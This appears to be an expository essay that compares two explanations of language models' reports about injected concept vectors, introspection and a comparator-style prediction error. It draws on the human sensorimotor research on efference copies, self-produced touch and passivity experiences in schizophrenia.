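# Injected activations in language models: introspection or a comparator's error signal?

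## What models report when a concept is injected, and two explanations of it

Concept injection tests what a language model can report about its own internal activity. An experimenter computes a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as "dust", adds it to the model's activity while the model runs, and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Some models answer yes on a sizeable share of these trials, and often name the concept, but almost never answer yes when nothing has been added. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the first such experiments, which Lindsey ran on Claude models made by his employer, Anthropic.

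Injecting a concept is an attractive method because the experimenter knows what was injected and can check the model's account against it. This check is useful because language models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so a model can produce a fluent account of its thinking whether or not anything inside it corresponds to that account.

Researchers disagree about what a correct answer shows. The model may be monitoring its own states, or a simpler mechanism may be comparing the network's actual activity with its expected activity and responding when the gap crosses a threshold. Psychologists call such a mechanism a comparator, and have used it to explain how people tell movements they make from movements that happen to them. The dispute is partly about words, since introspection is hard to define precisely even in humans, as Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests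 Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) points out. But the two explanations also describe different mechanisms, so experiments can provide evidence for one or the other.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running vector at a token position the residual stream, and the numbers in it activations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) examines OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers and uses vectors of 5,120 numbers.

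Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP, a small network of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process to get the next one.

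Rubin and colleagues draw all this as a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer. The grid helps show what an intervention can reach. A change to one cell affects the cells above it in the same column and, through attention, cells in higher rows of later columns. It cannot affect earlier columns or lower rows, and it leaves the words of the prompt unchanged.

### Making a steering vector and adding it

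The vector that an experimenter injects is a steering vector, and the usual way to get one is by subtraction. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}." and recorded the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the model's reply. From this recording he subtracted the average recording for other words:

v(dust) = a("Tell me about dust.") − average of a("Tell me about w.") over other words w

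where a stands for the recorded activations. The subtraction removes whatever all such prompts share, for instance their grammar and the fact that a reply is due, and leaves what is particular to dust. Lindsey also made vectors from pairs of prompts. A text in capital letters minus a control text gave a vector for "all caps". He is open about the weak point of either recipe, which is that the resulting vector may carry other meanings for the model besides the intended one.

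Injection itself is one addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a token position after the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the strength. The experimenter repeats the addition at every position in a stretch of text, and all later layers receive h' instead of h.

The value of α means different things in different papers. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) rescale v to the length of h, because in their main model, Gemma-3-27B, the raw concept vectors grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41. Their α of 0.2 therefore adds a vector one fifth as long as h. If the two vectors are at right angles, as unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions nearly are, this tilts h by about 11 degrees. In their main setting, Rubin and colleagues add a vector four times as long as a typical activation, which would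 tilt it by about 76 degrees. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) also worked on Gemma-3-27B and also settled on layer 37 of its 62, but they used a strength of 4 on their own scale, so it can't be read as twenty times the 0.2.

### Lindsey's experiment

In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, then begins a first trial and asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts at the line break just before "Trial 1", so it doesn't affect how the model processes the explanation, and it continues through the model's whole reply.

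With no injection, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected nothing. With the vector for "dust" injected, it reported a sense of dust that was "artificially prominent in my processing" and concluded that this was probably an injected thought. Lindsey warns that descriptions of how intense or foreign the thought felt may be invented, perhaps with encouragement from the prompt. The experiment can verify only whether the model reported an injection when there was one (detection) and, separately, whether it named the right concept (identification).

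In the systematic version of the experiment, Lindsey drew 50 words at random, computed a vector for each, and injected the vectors at different layers of nine production Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. A reply passed if it was coherent, answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept word. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of trials at its best layer, about two thirds of the way up the network, with an injection strength of 2. The success rate was similar at strength 4 but dropped sharply at other layers.

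In 100 trials without injection, none of the production models claimed to detect an injection. At 95% confidence, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is well below 20%.

Most trials failed, and they failed in several ways:

- The model denied any injection. This was typical at low strengths, though some concepts went unreported at strengths that were enough for others.
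- The model denied an injection while the concept leaked into its wording. Under the vector for "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".
- At high strengths the concept took over. The vector for "dust" led to a remark about a faint speck of dust, as if there were one to see, and the vector for "vegetables" to a reply about how healthy vegetables are. Stronger injections produced garbled text.
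- In later layers the model sometimes reported an injection only after it had blurted the word out. In one reply it was halfway through a denial when it wrote "amphitheaters", then broke off and changed its answer to yes.
- Some models reported injections on control trials. Opus 4.1 never did, but this happened with several "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic trains to avoid refusing requests.

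Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it had some success with every category of concept Lindsey tried. It also occasionally answered yes when the injected vector was random, but only when that vector was much larger than the concept vectors.

Lindsey ran the same test on base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but have not had the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. These models answered yes fairly often whether or not he had injected anything. None scored above zero on net performance, which is the rate of correct reports on injection trials minus the false positive rate. Macar and colleagues found that detection is strongest when an open model answers in its trained assistant persona, and they conclude that post-training largely brings the ability out. Pretraining alone does not seem to be enough for whatever produces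 the reports to show up in yes-or-no answers.

The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining injection, the share of yes answers from Opus 4.1 rose from 20% to 42% of 50 trials under injection. Only two of those replies gave any sign of what he had injected.

### Why the order of the words matters

The argument depends on the requirement that the report come before the concept word. A language model takes its own earlier output as input. Once it has written "amphitheaters" in a reply about something else, any reader could spot the oddity in the text, so the model could answer yes without access to its internal activity.

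When a reply opens by reporting an injected thought, its run and a control run have the same prompt and the same words up to the point where the replies diverge. Only the activations differ, apart from random sampling, which averages out over many trials. So the difference in activations must cause the higher rate of yes answers. The model cannot have gotten the answer by reading its own output, because the output does not yet contain it.

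This establishes where the cause lies but not what kind of cause it is. A steering vector might just push the model towards the word "yes", so Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions and found no rise in yes answers. But Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, traced the whole effect in the small model Llama-3.1-8B to a general shift towards yes.

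Lindsey also considered that an injected concept might create an impulse to talk about it, and that claiming to detect it might be the easiest way for the model to do so. He changed the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect it. Opus 4.1 still reported injections on 18% of 50 trials. If the model had been claiming detection just to mention the concept, the rate should have dropped further.

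### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey proposes that a model shows introspective awareness if it can describe some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four conditions.

*Accuracy.* The description is true of the state.

A description is *grounded* if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model describes itself as a transformer because its training data contained that sentence, the description is accurate but not grounded.

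*Internality.* The causal path from state to description stays inside the network and does not pass through text that the model has already written.

*Metacognitive representation.* The description comes from an internal representation of the state, and is more than a direct translation of the state into words.

Lindsey illustrates the last condition with a model that is asked what it is thinking about and, at the same time, stimulated to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", a normal way to answer that question, and the stimulation then supplies the next word. The sentence is accurate, grounded and internal, but before the last word nothing in the model registered the presence of a thought about love.

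Lindsey tested the first three conditions directly. The grader checked accuracy, the injection causally manipulated the state, and the rule about word order addressed internality. He did not test the fourth directly, which he calls an important limitation. Instead, he argues for it indirectly. An active representation of "love" pushes the model to say "love", but not to say "yes" when asked about unexpected thoughts. Some intermediate step has to turn the presence of the concept into a "yes", and Lindsey takes that step to be recognition of the state.

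He concedes, however, that the recognition need not capture the whole thought. It might register one property of the thought, such as its being unusual in the context. A mechanism that registers only unusualness could be very modest, and most of the later argument is about whether the mechanism registers anything more.

### Detection rates since then

The 20% figure describes Claude models from 2025, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues still cited it as the result for Claude in November 2026. The newer measurements come mostly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and inject concepts into. Shiller (2026) reran the existing set-ups on a wide range of models for the research organisation Eleos AI. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller notes that outsiders cannot directly assess the most plausible candidates for the ability, because only the leading companies have access to those models'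 internals.

The studies may not count the same things, and Macar and colleagues define their measures most clearly. Their detection rate is P(detect | injection), the probability of a report given an injection, and their false positive rate is P(detect | no injection). Their introspection rate is P(detect and identify | injection), which is closest to Lindsey's 20%. They also measure forced identification, in which they write the opening of a yes answer into the model's turn (a prefill) and check whether the model completes it with the right concept. This separates the ability to name a concept from the tendency to report one.

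Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, in *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), gives their peak detection rates as 53.9% and 31.7%. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested six models that accept images as well as text. They showed each model a plain grey picture, injected a concept into its reply, and asked what it saw and whether it had an injected thought. They counted the concept as named only if the model also did not list it as visible in the picture.

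| Model | Study | Reports an injection | Reports and names it | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald; peak rate from 商傳媒 | up to 53.9% | some of the time | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald; peak rate from 商傳媒 | up to 31.7% | some of the time | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |
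| Qwen3-VL-8B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 61.3% | 4.7% | 0 of 151 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 28.0% | 10.0% | 0 of 51 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 30.0% | 6.7% | 28 of 151 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 8.7% | 0.7% | 150 of 151 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0 of 151 |

Some models detect injections much better than they identify them. Qwen3-VL-8B reports more injections than any other model in the table but can name hardly any of the injected concepts. Size is also a poor guide to detection, since this model has 8 billion parameters and does better than a related model with 35 billion. The false positives of LLaVA and InternVL all came from control trials with a picture of an object. In these trials, InternVL would report an association with the object, such as "ripe"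 for an apple, as its injected thought.

These rates are best cases, because researchers try many layers and strengths and report the combination that worked. This inflates the result if they choose the combination using the same concepts they score. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured this inflation in Gemma-3-27B, which named 38% of the 50 concepts used to choose the setting and 33% of 100 new ones. The drop is small, so the effect is real in that model. Control samples also vary widely in size. Zero false positives in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, while 3 in 972 puts the rate below 1%. Averages can also hide wide variation across concepts. When Macar and colleagues split 500 concepts at a detection rate of 32%, 242 were at or above that rate and 258 were below it.

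Changing the prompt alone can greatly change how often a model reports an injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which by default denied almost every injection. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the rate of reports from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. A low score may therefore reflect a trained habit of denial. Training can also raise scores. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to 100% detection and 84% identification, but training on detection alone did little to improve identification. A high score after such training is weak evidence that the model has a general grasp of its own states.

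Even the finding about base models depends on the question asked. Rubin and colleagues perturbed one of nine numbered sentences in the prompt and asked the model which one it was. The base version of OLMo 3 32B chose correctly 89.6% of the time when they injected at the lowest layer and 37.7% of the time when they injected at layer 6. Chance was 11.1%. So a model without post-training can use information about a perturbation to pick a location. This result is compatible with Lindsey's, since he asked his base models whether there had been an injection at all. It suggests that post-training may affect how a model answers more than what information it has available.

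Shiller calls the results from the first year of this work "fairly messy" and argues that complicating factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. That seems fair for the open models. Several of them, from more than one laboratory, detect injections with few false positives, which is hard to dismiss, but reliable identification of the injected concept is rarer.

### Two accounts of the same report

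Lindsey thought detection was the part that needed explaining. Steered models talk about the injected concept anyway, so it is no surprise that a model does so once it has detected the concept. But to detect it, the model has to compute whether its activity fits the rest of the context. He suggested that this could be done by an anomaly detector, which becomes active when activations deviate from their expected values.

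The simplest such detector needs only one MLP layer, in which each of many directions in activation space has its own neuron that fires when activity along that direction exceeds its normal level. Lindsey noted that this is too simple because the normal level depends on the prompt. Activity for "dust" is expected in a conversation about cleaning but not in one about tax law, so the level the detector treats as normal must change with the context. He also noted that some concepts are easier to detect than others, so the detector may cover only certain directions. Since no one injected concepts during training, the detector must have developed for some other purpose.

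According to the *comparator account*, the model's report expresses a prediction error and nothing more. Part of the network predicts from the context what the activity should be, and another part subtracts this prediction, ĥ, from the actual activity, h'. If the prediction is good, ĥ is close to h, and the error, h' − ĥ, is roughly αv, the injected vector. A large enough error triggers the answer yes, which post-training has taught the model to put in the first person. The account is compatible with the model naming the concept correctly, because the error points in the concept's direction, and steering toward a concept may lead the model to name it anyway. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) defend a closely related view. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from manipulations of the input, and they attributed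 the successes to generic anomaly detection.

According to the *self-monitoring account*, the model's report depends on representing its state as its own. The network represents the concept "dust", and it also represents that this concept is now active in itself and that the conversation did not call for it. Philosophers and psychologists call this a second-order representation, which is a representation of a property of another representation in the same system. The model might well use an error signal to form it, but the account requires more than that signal, because a measure of how far activity has strayed from expectation need not carry information about whose activity it is or whether it came from inside or outside. Singh and colleagues make second-order computation a condition for introspection, and they add that task performance alone can never establish it without a test on which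 first-order and second-order accounts predict different results.

Some researchers reject the choice between introspection and a comparator. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts detecting an internally induced change as introspective access, on conditions much like Lindsey's. The report must be grounded and internal, and must involve more than the change directly producing a reply. Under that definition, a comparator that met the conditions would be one way of introspecting, and the comparator account is compatible with this use of the word. The two accounts still differ over whether a model that answers yes represents that something in the activity is off, or that it is itself in a particular state that something else put there.

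## How a comparator tells self-produced signals from foreign ones

When people turn their eyes, the image of the room sweeps across the retina, but the room seems to stand still. If they press gently on an eyeball with a finger, the room seems to move. In the mid-nineteenth century, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz attributed the difference to the commands the brain sends to the eye muscles. In an ordinary eye movement, the brain can use its command to predict how the image will shift and compensate. A finger moves the eye without any such command, so the brain interprets the shift as movement in the world.

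Comparator models turn this idea into a mechanism, which researchers first used to explain how animals and people perceive and control their movements.

### From motor command to outside cause

In its usual form, the model goes through these steps:

1. The brain sends a motor command, u, to the muscles.
2. It keeps a copy of the command, which physiologists call the efference copy.
3. A forward model converts the copy into a predicted sensation, ŝ = F(x, u), where x is the brain's current estimate of the body's position.
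4. The senses return the actual sensation, s, which includes the effects of the movement and of anything else that happens at the same time.
5. A comparator subtracts the prediction from the sensation, which gives the prediction error, e = s − ŝ.
6. The brain attenuates (weakens) the part of the sensation that the forward model predicted.
7. It attributes the rest to an outside cause.

Suppose someone presses a finger into their own palm and the forward model predicts a force of 2 newtons. If the palm registers 2 newtons, the error is zero and the touch feels weak. If it registers 3 newtons, the brain attributes the extra newton to something else, such as another person pushing on the finger. But the same error arises if nobody else is pushing and the forward model has predicted too little, so the error alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

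The forward model performs the hardest task. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, who study how the brain controls movement, define it as a model that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and the motor command. An inverse model does the reverse, finding the command that would produce a particular change. Forward models help with control because the brain can use their predictions to guide fast movements before sensory feedback arrives. In *An internal model for sensorimotor integration* (1995), the same researchers had people move a hand in the dark while external forces acted on it, and then estimate where the hand was. They took how the errors in these estimates changed over time as direct evidence that the brain simulates the movement internally.

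### The fly with its head turned round

The modern form of the theory dates from a 1950 lecture by the biologists von Holst and Mittelstaedt, published as *Das Reafferenzprinzip*. They called the sensory input that an animal causes by moving "reafference" and the input that comes from events in the world "exafference". Their best-known evidence came from flies, which turn to follow a scene that moves around them. When a fly turns by itself, the scene sweeps across its eyes in much the same way, but the fly does not turn back. Its nervous system may switch off the reflex to follow the scene during the fly's own movements, or it may subtract the image motion it expects.

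To decide between these explanations, they rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the direction of image motion on its eyes. A fly that merely switched the reflex off should have moved normally, but it circled without stopping, which subtraction can explain. If the fly turns right by 10 units, it expects the image to move left by 10, or ŝ = −10. With its head reversed, the image moves right, so s = +10 and the error is 20 instead of zero. The scene seems to the fly to be moving right, so it turns right to follow, which increases the error.

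In the same year the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry reached a similar conclusion from experiments on inverted vision. He coined the term "corollary discharge", which later authors use for either the efference copy or the prediction made from it. The fly experiment illustrates well what a comparator would do but does not prove that flies have one. Mittelstaedt himself pointed out in 1951 that one could explain the fly's behaviour without a copy of the command.

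### One comparison for control and another for agency

Wolpert later worked with the psychologists Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Chris Frith to apply forward models to how people experience their movements. *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) describes two comparisons that are easy to confuse because both use the forward model.

To control a movement, the brain compares the predicted outcome of a command with the desired outcome before the movement begins, so it can adjust the command without waiting for feedback. Someone picking up a cup knows they want to lift it without spilling, but is probably unaware of the many small adjustments they make to grip and speed.

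The comparison that is supposed to underlie the sense of agency is between the predicted sensation and the actual one, and it happens after the movement. Only this comparison can distinguish self-produced sensations from foreign ones, because there is no sensation to compare before the movement.

In *The case for the comparator model*, the philosopher Carruthers (2010) states that the sense of agency arises when and only when the comparator finds that the predicted and actual sensations match. By the sense of agency he means the feeling of causing, controlling and ending an action. This is the strictest form of the link to agency, and it makes the model refutable. The model would be false if people kept their sense of agency without a representation of the predicted or the actual sensation, or if they had both but did not compare them. It would also be false if the comparator worked normally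 and no sense of agency followed.

A common objection is that people seem to feel like agents before feedback from their movements could arrive. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, people reported that their movements began about 80 milliseconds before they actually did. If they already felt like agents at that moment, the feeling cannot depend on that feedback. Carruthers replies that Libet's participants gave their reports afterwards. They may have added the feeling of agency later and dated it back to the start of the movement, and their reports cannot show whether they did.

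Carruthers is less confident about the comparator model as a whole. He finds that it needs a separate adjustment for each awkward result, with no principled way to predict which version will apply. Its main rival, the multifactorial weighting model of Matthis Synofzik and colleagues, fits those results more naturally, but he cannot see what would count as evidence against it, so he gives the comparator model the advantage.

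### Why people cannot tickle themselves

The best-known experiments on attenuation use tickling. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) had people move one robot's arm with their left hand while a second robot moved soft foam across their right palm. People rated the touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant when they produced it themselves than when a robot produced the same touch without them.

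The robots let the experimenters vary how closely the touch matched the hand's movement without changing the movement or the touch itself. In one condition, the foam moved 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds after the hand. In another, the experimenters rotated the foam's direction of movement by 30, 60 or 90 degrees relative to the hand's. The touch became steadily more tickly as the delay increased from 0 to 200 milliseconds and as the rotation increased from 0 to 90 degrees. If movement dulled all touch equally, neither change should have affected how tickly the touch felt. The researchers concluded that the brain predicts when and where the touch will occur, and that tickliness increases with the error in this prediction.

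Blakemore and colleagues reported in 2002 that none of the participants noticed the delays, even though the mismatch changed how the touch felt. A comparator can therefore affect perception without producing a report. A report needs some further step, such as a threshold that the error has to cross.

Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (1999), in *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation*, looked for the comparison in the brain by scanning six people as they moved a rod with their right hand so that foam on it touched their left palm. In other conditions, they moved the rod with the foam out of reach, the experimenter moved the rod, or they kept still and nothing touched the palm. The secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, was less active when people produced the touch than when the experimenter did. Activity in the cerebellum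 predicted activity in the touch areas only during self-produced touch. One would expect this if the cerebellum contains the forward model and supplies the attenuating signal. But the sample was very small, and a correlation between two regions does not show which influences the other.

### Matching a force

Tickliness ratings are subjective, so it is hard to say from them how much weaker a self-produced touch feels. Shergill, Bays and colleagues measured the difference in newtons in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003). They began with six pairs of people, who took turns pressing on each other's left index finger. The experimenters told each person to press exactly as hard as the other had just pressed, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force started at 0.25 newtons and rose by an average of 3.2 newtons over eight turns, or about 38% per turn. Each person apparently felt their partner's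 push at full strength and their own at reduced strength.

To check this, the researchers tested another 12 people one at a time. A motor pressed on the left index finger for three seconds with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and the participant then reproduced the force. Participants consistently pressed too hard when they used their right hand directly, but were much more accurate when they controlled the motor with a joystick. The line relating their force to the target force was 49% steeper with direct pressing than with the joystick, and started 0.53 newtons higher. If the joystick settings had been perfectly accurate, a person pressing directly would have used about 2 newtons to reproduce 1. The researchers conclude that a force feels about half as strong when people generate it themselves.

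Participants probably weren't just paying less attention to their own touch, since their task was to judge the force. The result also shows that attenuation is partial, because people would not feel their own touch at all if the brain subtracted the prediction completely.

Participants knew that they controlled the force both when they pressed directly and when they used the joystick, but only direct pressing made it feel much weaker. Shergill and colleagues explain that the brain does not use its predictive mechanism for the joystick because it relates movement to force in an unusual way. To be attenuated, then, a sensation has to match a prediction from a forward model that has learned how the movement and the sensation go together. Knowing that one is producing the sensation does not appear to be enough.

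### Correcting a movement without noticing

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, asked how much people know about a mismatch they are correcting. Thirteen people drew lines straight ahead on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed the line from a computer screen instead. On some trials the computer tilted the displayed line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right.

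Participants moved their hand in the opposite direction, so that the line on the screen was straight. When asked afterwards which way their hand had gone, they grossly underestimated how far it had deviated, and nine of them misjudged the direction. They did no better in a second session, where they drew the movement with their eyes closed instead of describing it. Something in the motor system must have registered the mismatch for the hand to correct for it, but participants had little access to this information.

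An unpublished study by Günther Knoblich and Tilo Kircher, which Blakemore and colleagues describe, found a similar gap in time. People drew circles while a dot on a screen copied their movements, and they lifted the pen as soon as they noticed that the dot had changed speed. They began to compensate for the change well before they lifted the pen.

These findings seem to count against the comparator model of agency, since people felt in control of movements that they could not describe correctly. Carruthers answers that the model does not require people to be aware of the actual sensation. The brain only has to represent the sensation and use it in the comparison, and the accurate corrections show that it does represent it. This is a fair defence, but if a mismatch of several degrees leaves the sense of agency intact, the comparator must tolerate some error, whereas Carruthers's strict statement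 of the model requires an exact match.

This tolerance varies widely between experiments. In *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people tracking a target noticed a rotation of 60 degrees but not one of 20 degrees, although the smaller rotation changed their movements. In *Exploring the time window for causal inference*, a computer rotated a cursor by random amounts of up to 17.5 degrees. The participants did not know about the rotations, and none reported noticing them. People notice smaller distortions when they are looking for them. Any test for a comparator therefore has to measure the tolerance under the conditions of that test.

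### Weighting the error by its precision

An error of a given size can be alarming or trivial, depending on how accurate predictions usually are. A cursor that strays 15 degrees from its expected path is a surprise with a good mouse but much less of one with a worn-out mouse that often slips. A useful comparator should allow for this. The simplest way is to divide the error by its usual spread:

z = |s − ŝ| / σ

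where σ is the standard deviation of the error when nothing has interfered with the movement. Suppose that someone expects to see a cursor move at an angle of 10° and sees it move at 25°. The error is 15°. If σ is 5°, the score is 15/5 = 3. If σ is 15°, the score is 15/15 = 1. A comparator that responds to scores above 2 would respond in the first situation and not in the second, though the cursor did exactly the same thing in both.

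The threshold of 2 corresponds to 10° when σ is 5° and to 30° when σ is 15°. If errors follow a normal distribution, the comparator will respond to about 5% of undisturbed movements in both cases. Weighting by precision thus keeps the false positive rate steady as noise increases, but it also makes the comparator miss larger disturbances.

Both the prediction and the senses contribute to σ. If their errors are independent, then

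σ² = σ²(prediction) + σ²(senses)

If the prediction has a standard deviation of 3° and vision has one of 4°, σ is 5°. If either becomes less reliable, the same mismatch gets a lower score.

Precision is usually defined as 1/σ², so z is the error multiplied by the square root of the precision. Some models multiply the error by the precision itself. In the example this gives 0.6 and about 0.07 instead of 3 and 1, so the unreliable prediction reduces the signal by a factor of nine instead of three. Both kinds of model reduce the signal when the prediction is unreliable, but their thresholds are not comparable.

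Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, use precision weighting in a simulated agent whose "sense of control" depends on how accurate its predictions are. In their example, an experienced inline skater on rough ground gets noisy feedback from the skates but still feels in control. They also draw on the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, who separates a low-level sense of motor control, which mainly detects that something is wrong, from higher levels that also detect what is wrong. Some language models show a similar split when they detect an injected concept but cannot name it.

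### What to look for in a test

A comparator responds to mismatch, so its output should rise as the mismatch grows. Preston and Newport (2014) tested this with 22 people in *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*. Participants reached for a target with a hidden hand and watched a cursor that either followed the hand exactly or moved at an angle to it. After each reach they said whether they or the computer had controlled the cursor. The share of "self" answers fell smoothly as the angle grew. A simple threshold model, shown in the right-hand column of the table, comes close to reproducing these results. It assumes that perception has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4.8° and that people answer "computer" whenever the perceived error exceeds 8.6°, or about 1.8 standard deviations.

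| Rotation of the cursor | "Self" answers | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 92.8% | 93% |
| 4° | 85.9% | 83% |
| 8° | 54.9% | 55% |
| 12° | 28.5% | 24% |

A model with two adjustable numbers should fit four points reasonably well, so the fit is weak evidence for the model. But it shows that noise can turn a sharp threshold into a gradual curve. People who walked through a virtual environment in *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories* gave a similar curve. Their "self" answers fell from 95.7% with no deviation to 6.0% at 30 degrees, and their average threshold was 14.7 degrees.

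To identify a comparator, an experiment has to show that the response changes with the mismatch between the predicted and actual signals while the signal itself stays the same. Blakemore and colleagues did this by delaying the tickling foam. A graded response is not enough, because almost any detector responds more often to a stronger signal.

A stricter test changes the prediction. If the forward model learns to expect a signal that would otherwise seem foreign, both the error and the response to it should disappear. Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019, *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*) had 30 people tap a sensor with their right index finger and receive a tap on the left one, either immediately or 100 milliseconds later. After 500 taps without a delay, only an immediate tap felt weaker than an external one. After 500 delayed taps, the delayed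 tap felt weaker than before and the immediate tap felt stronger. Participants who changed more on one measure also tended to change more on the other (r = 0.47).

The same researchers found a smaller effect on tickling in another 30 people. Without training on a delay, participants typically chose a touch delayed by 150 milliseconds as the more ticklish one 80% of the time, compared with 60% after training with that delay. The new prediction evidently reduced the error but didn't remove it.

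Later work complicates this result. Fritz and Zimmermann (2023), in *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch*, found attenuation at delays of 0, 100 and 400 milliseconds, and training with a delay made no difference in their first two experiments. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* reports that touching oneself makes a simultaneous tickle by another person less ticklish, although one's own movement does not predict that tickle, and attributes this to a more general inhibition. Some apparent cancellation may therefore not depend on a precise prediction. The strongest evidence for a comparator is a reversal like the one in the tapping experiment, where the once-expected signal becomes more noticeable as the once-unexpected one fades.

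Another way to test for a comparator is to vary the precision of its prediction, because the same mismatch should be less likely to trigger a response when the prediction is unreliable. Preston and Newport trained people for 80 reaches with a cursor that deviated at random by up to 10 degrees to either side. Participants then answered "self" on 68.7% of test trials, compared with 62.9% after training with an accurate cursor. They aimed no better or worse, so a change in their reaching does not explain the difference. Precision weighting predicts this increase, but the increase was small and occurred across all the angles. Participants answered only one kind of question, so the noisy training may simply have made them more willing to say "self".

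A comparator also does not need to represent a self, since even a fly could subtract a predicted signal from the actual one. Carruthers regards the human sense of agency as a form of self-consciousness, though one that need not involve the ability to attribute mental states to oneself. The comparator supplies at most the signal on which that sense depends. A system that can tell a push on the hand from a rotated cursor must use information besides the size of the error.

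## When people disown their own movements and thoughts

Some people with schizophrenia report that somebody else is moving their body or putting thoughts into their mind. Psychiatrists call the first a delusion of control and the second thought insertion. Both are passivity experiences, in which a person experiences their own actions, feelings or thoughts as the work of someone or something else. Chris Frith used the comparator to explain both, and his theory is the best-known attempt to explain how a prediction error could lead someone to report outside interference.

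The patients' reports resemble a language model's report of an injection, but nobody has put anything into the patients, so their reports would count as false positives in an injection experiment. By contrast, neurosurgeons have used electrodes to set off movements or sensations that the patients then had to make sense of.

### What patients report

Blakemore and colleagues quote a patient who said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." *Agency and Anxiety* describes another who believed that someone had inserted a computer in his brain and said, "It makes me turn to the left or right." Neither doubted whose body was moving, but both felt that they weren't controlling it. Philosophers would say that these patients kept their sense of ownership and lost their sense of agency.

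Blakemore and colleagues note that patients with delusions of control usually make the movements they intended to make. This sets the delusions apart from two disorders that can follow brain damage. In people with an anarchic hand, one hand handles objects against their will. One woman, whose right hand had picked up a pencil and begun to scribble, complained that it "will not do what I want it to do". People with utilisation behaviour use objects because they see them, whether or not the situation calls for it. When an examiner asks why, they say they thought the examiner wanted them to.

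| Disorder | Does the action fit the person's intention? | What the person reports |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion of control | Usually | Someone or something else is controlling me |
| Anarchic hand | No | My hand is acting of its own accord |
| Utilisation behaviour | There was no intention for it to fit | I meant to do it |

A person can therefore feel controlled while doing what they intended, or feel in control of an action they never intended. The woman with the anarchic hand correctly noticed that her hand was acting against her wishes, but she blamed the hand and did not think another person was moving it.

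*Thought Insertion Clarified* (Ratcliffe and Wilkinson, 2015) discusses the two reports of thought insertion that philosophers cite most often. In one, a patient says that thoughts such as "Kill God" come from a man called Chris, and adds, "It's just like my mind working, but it isn't." In the other, a patient describes admiring a garden through the window when the thoughts of the television presenter Eamonn Andrews arrived, and says, "He treats my mind like a screen".

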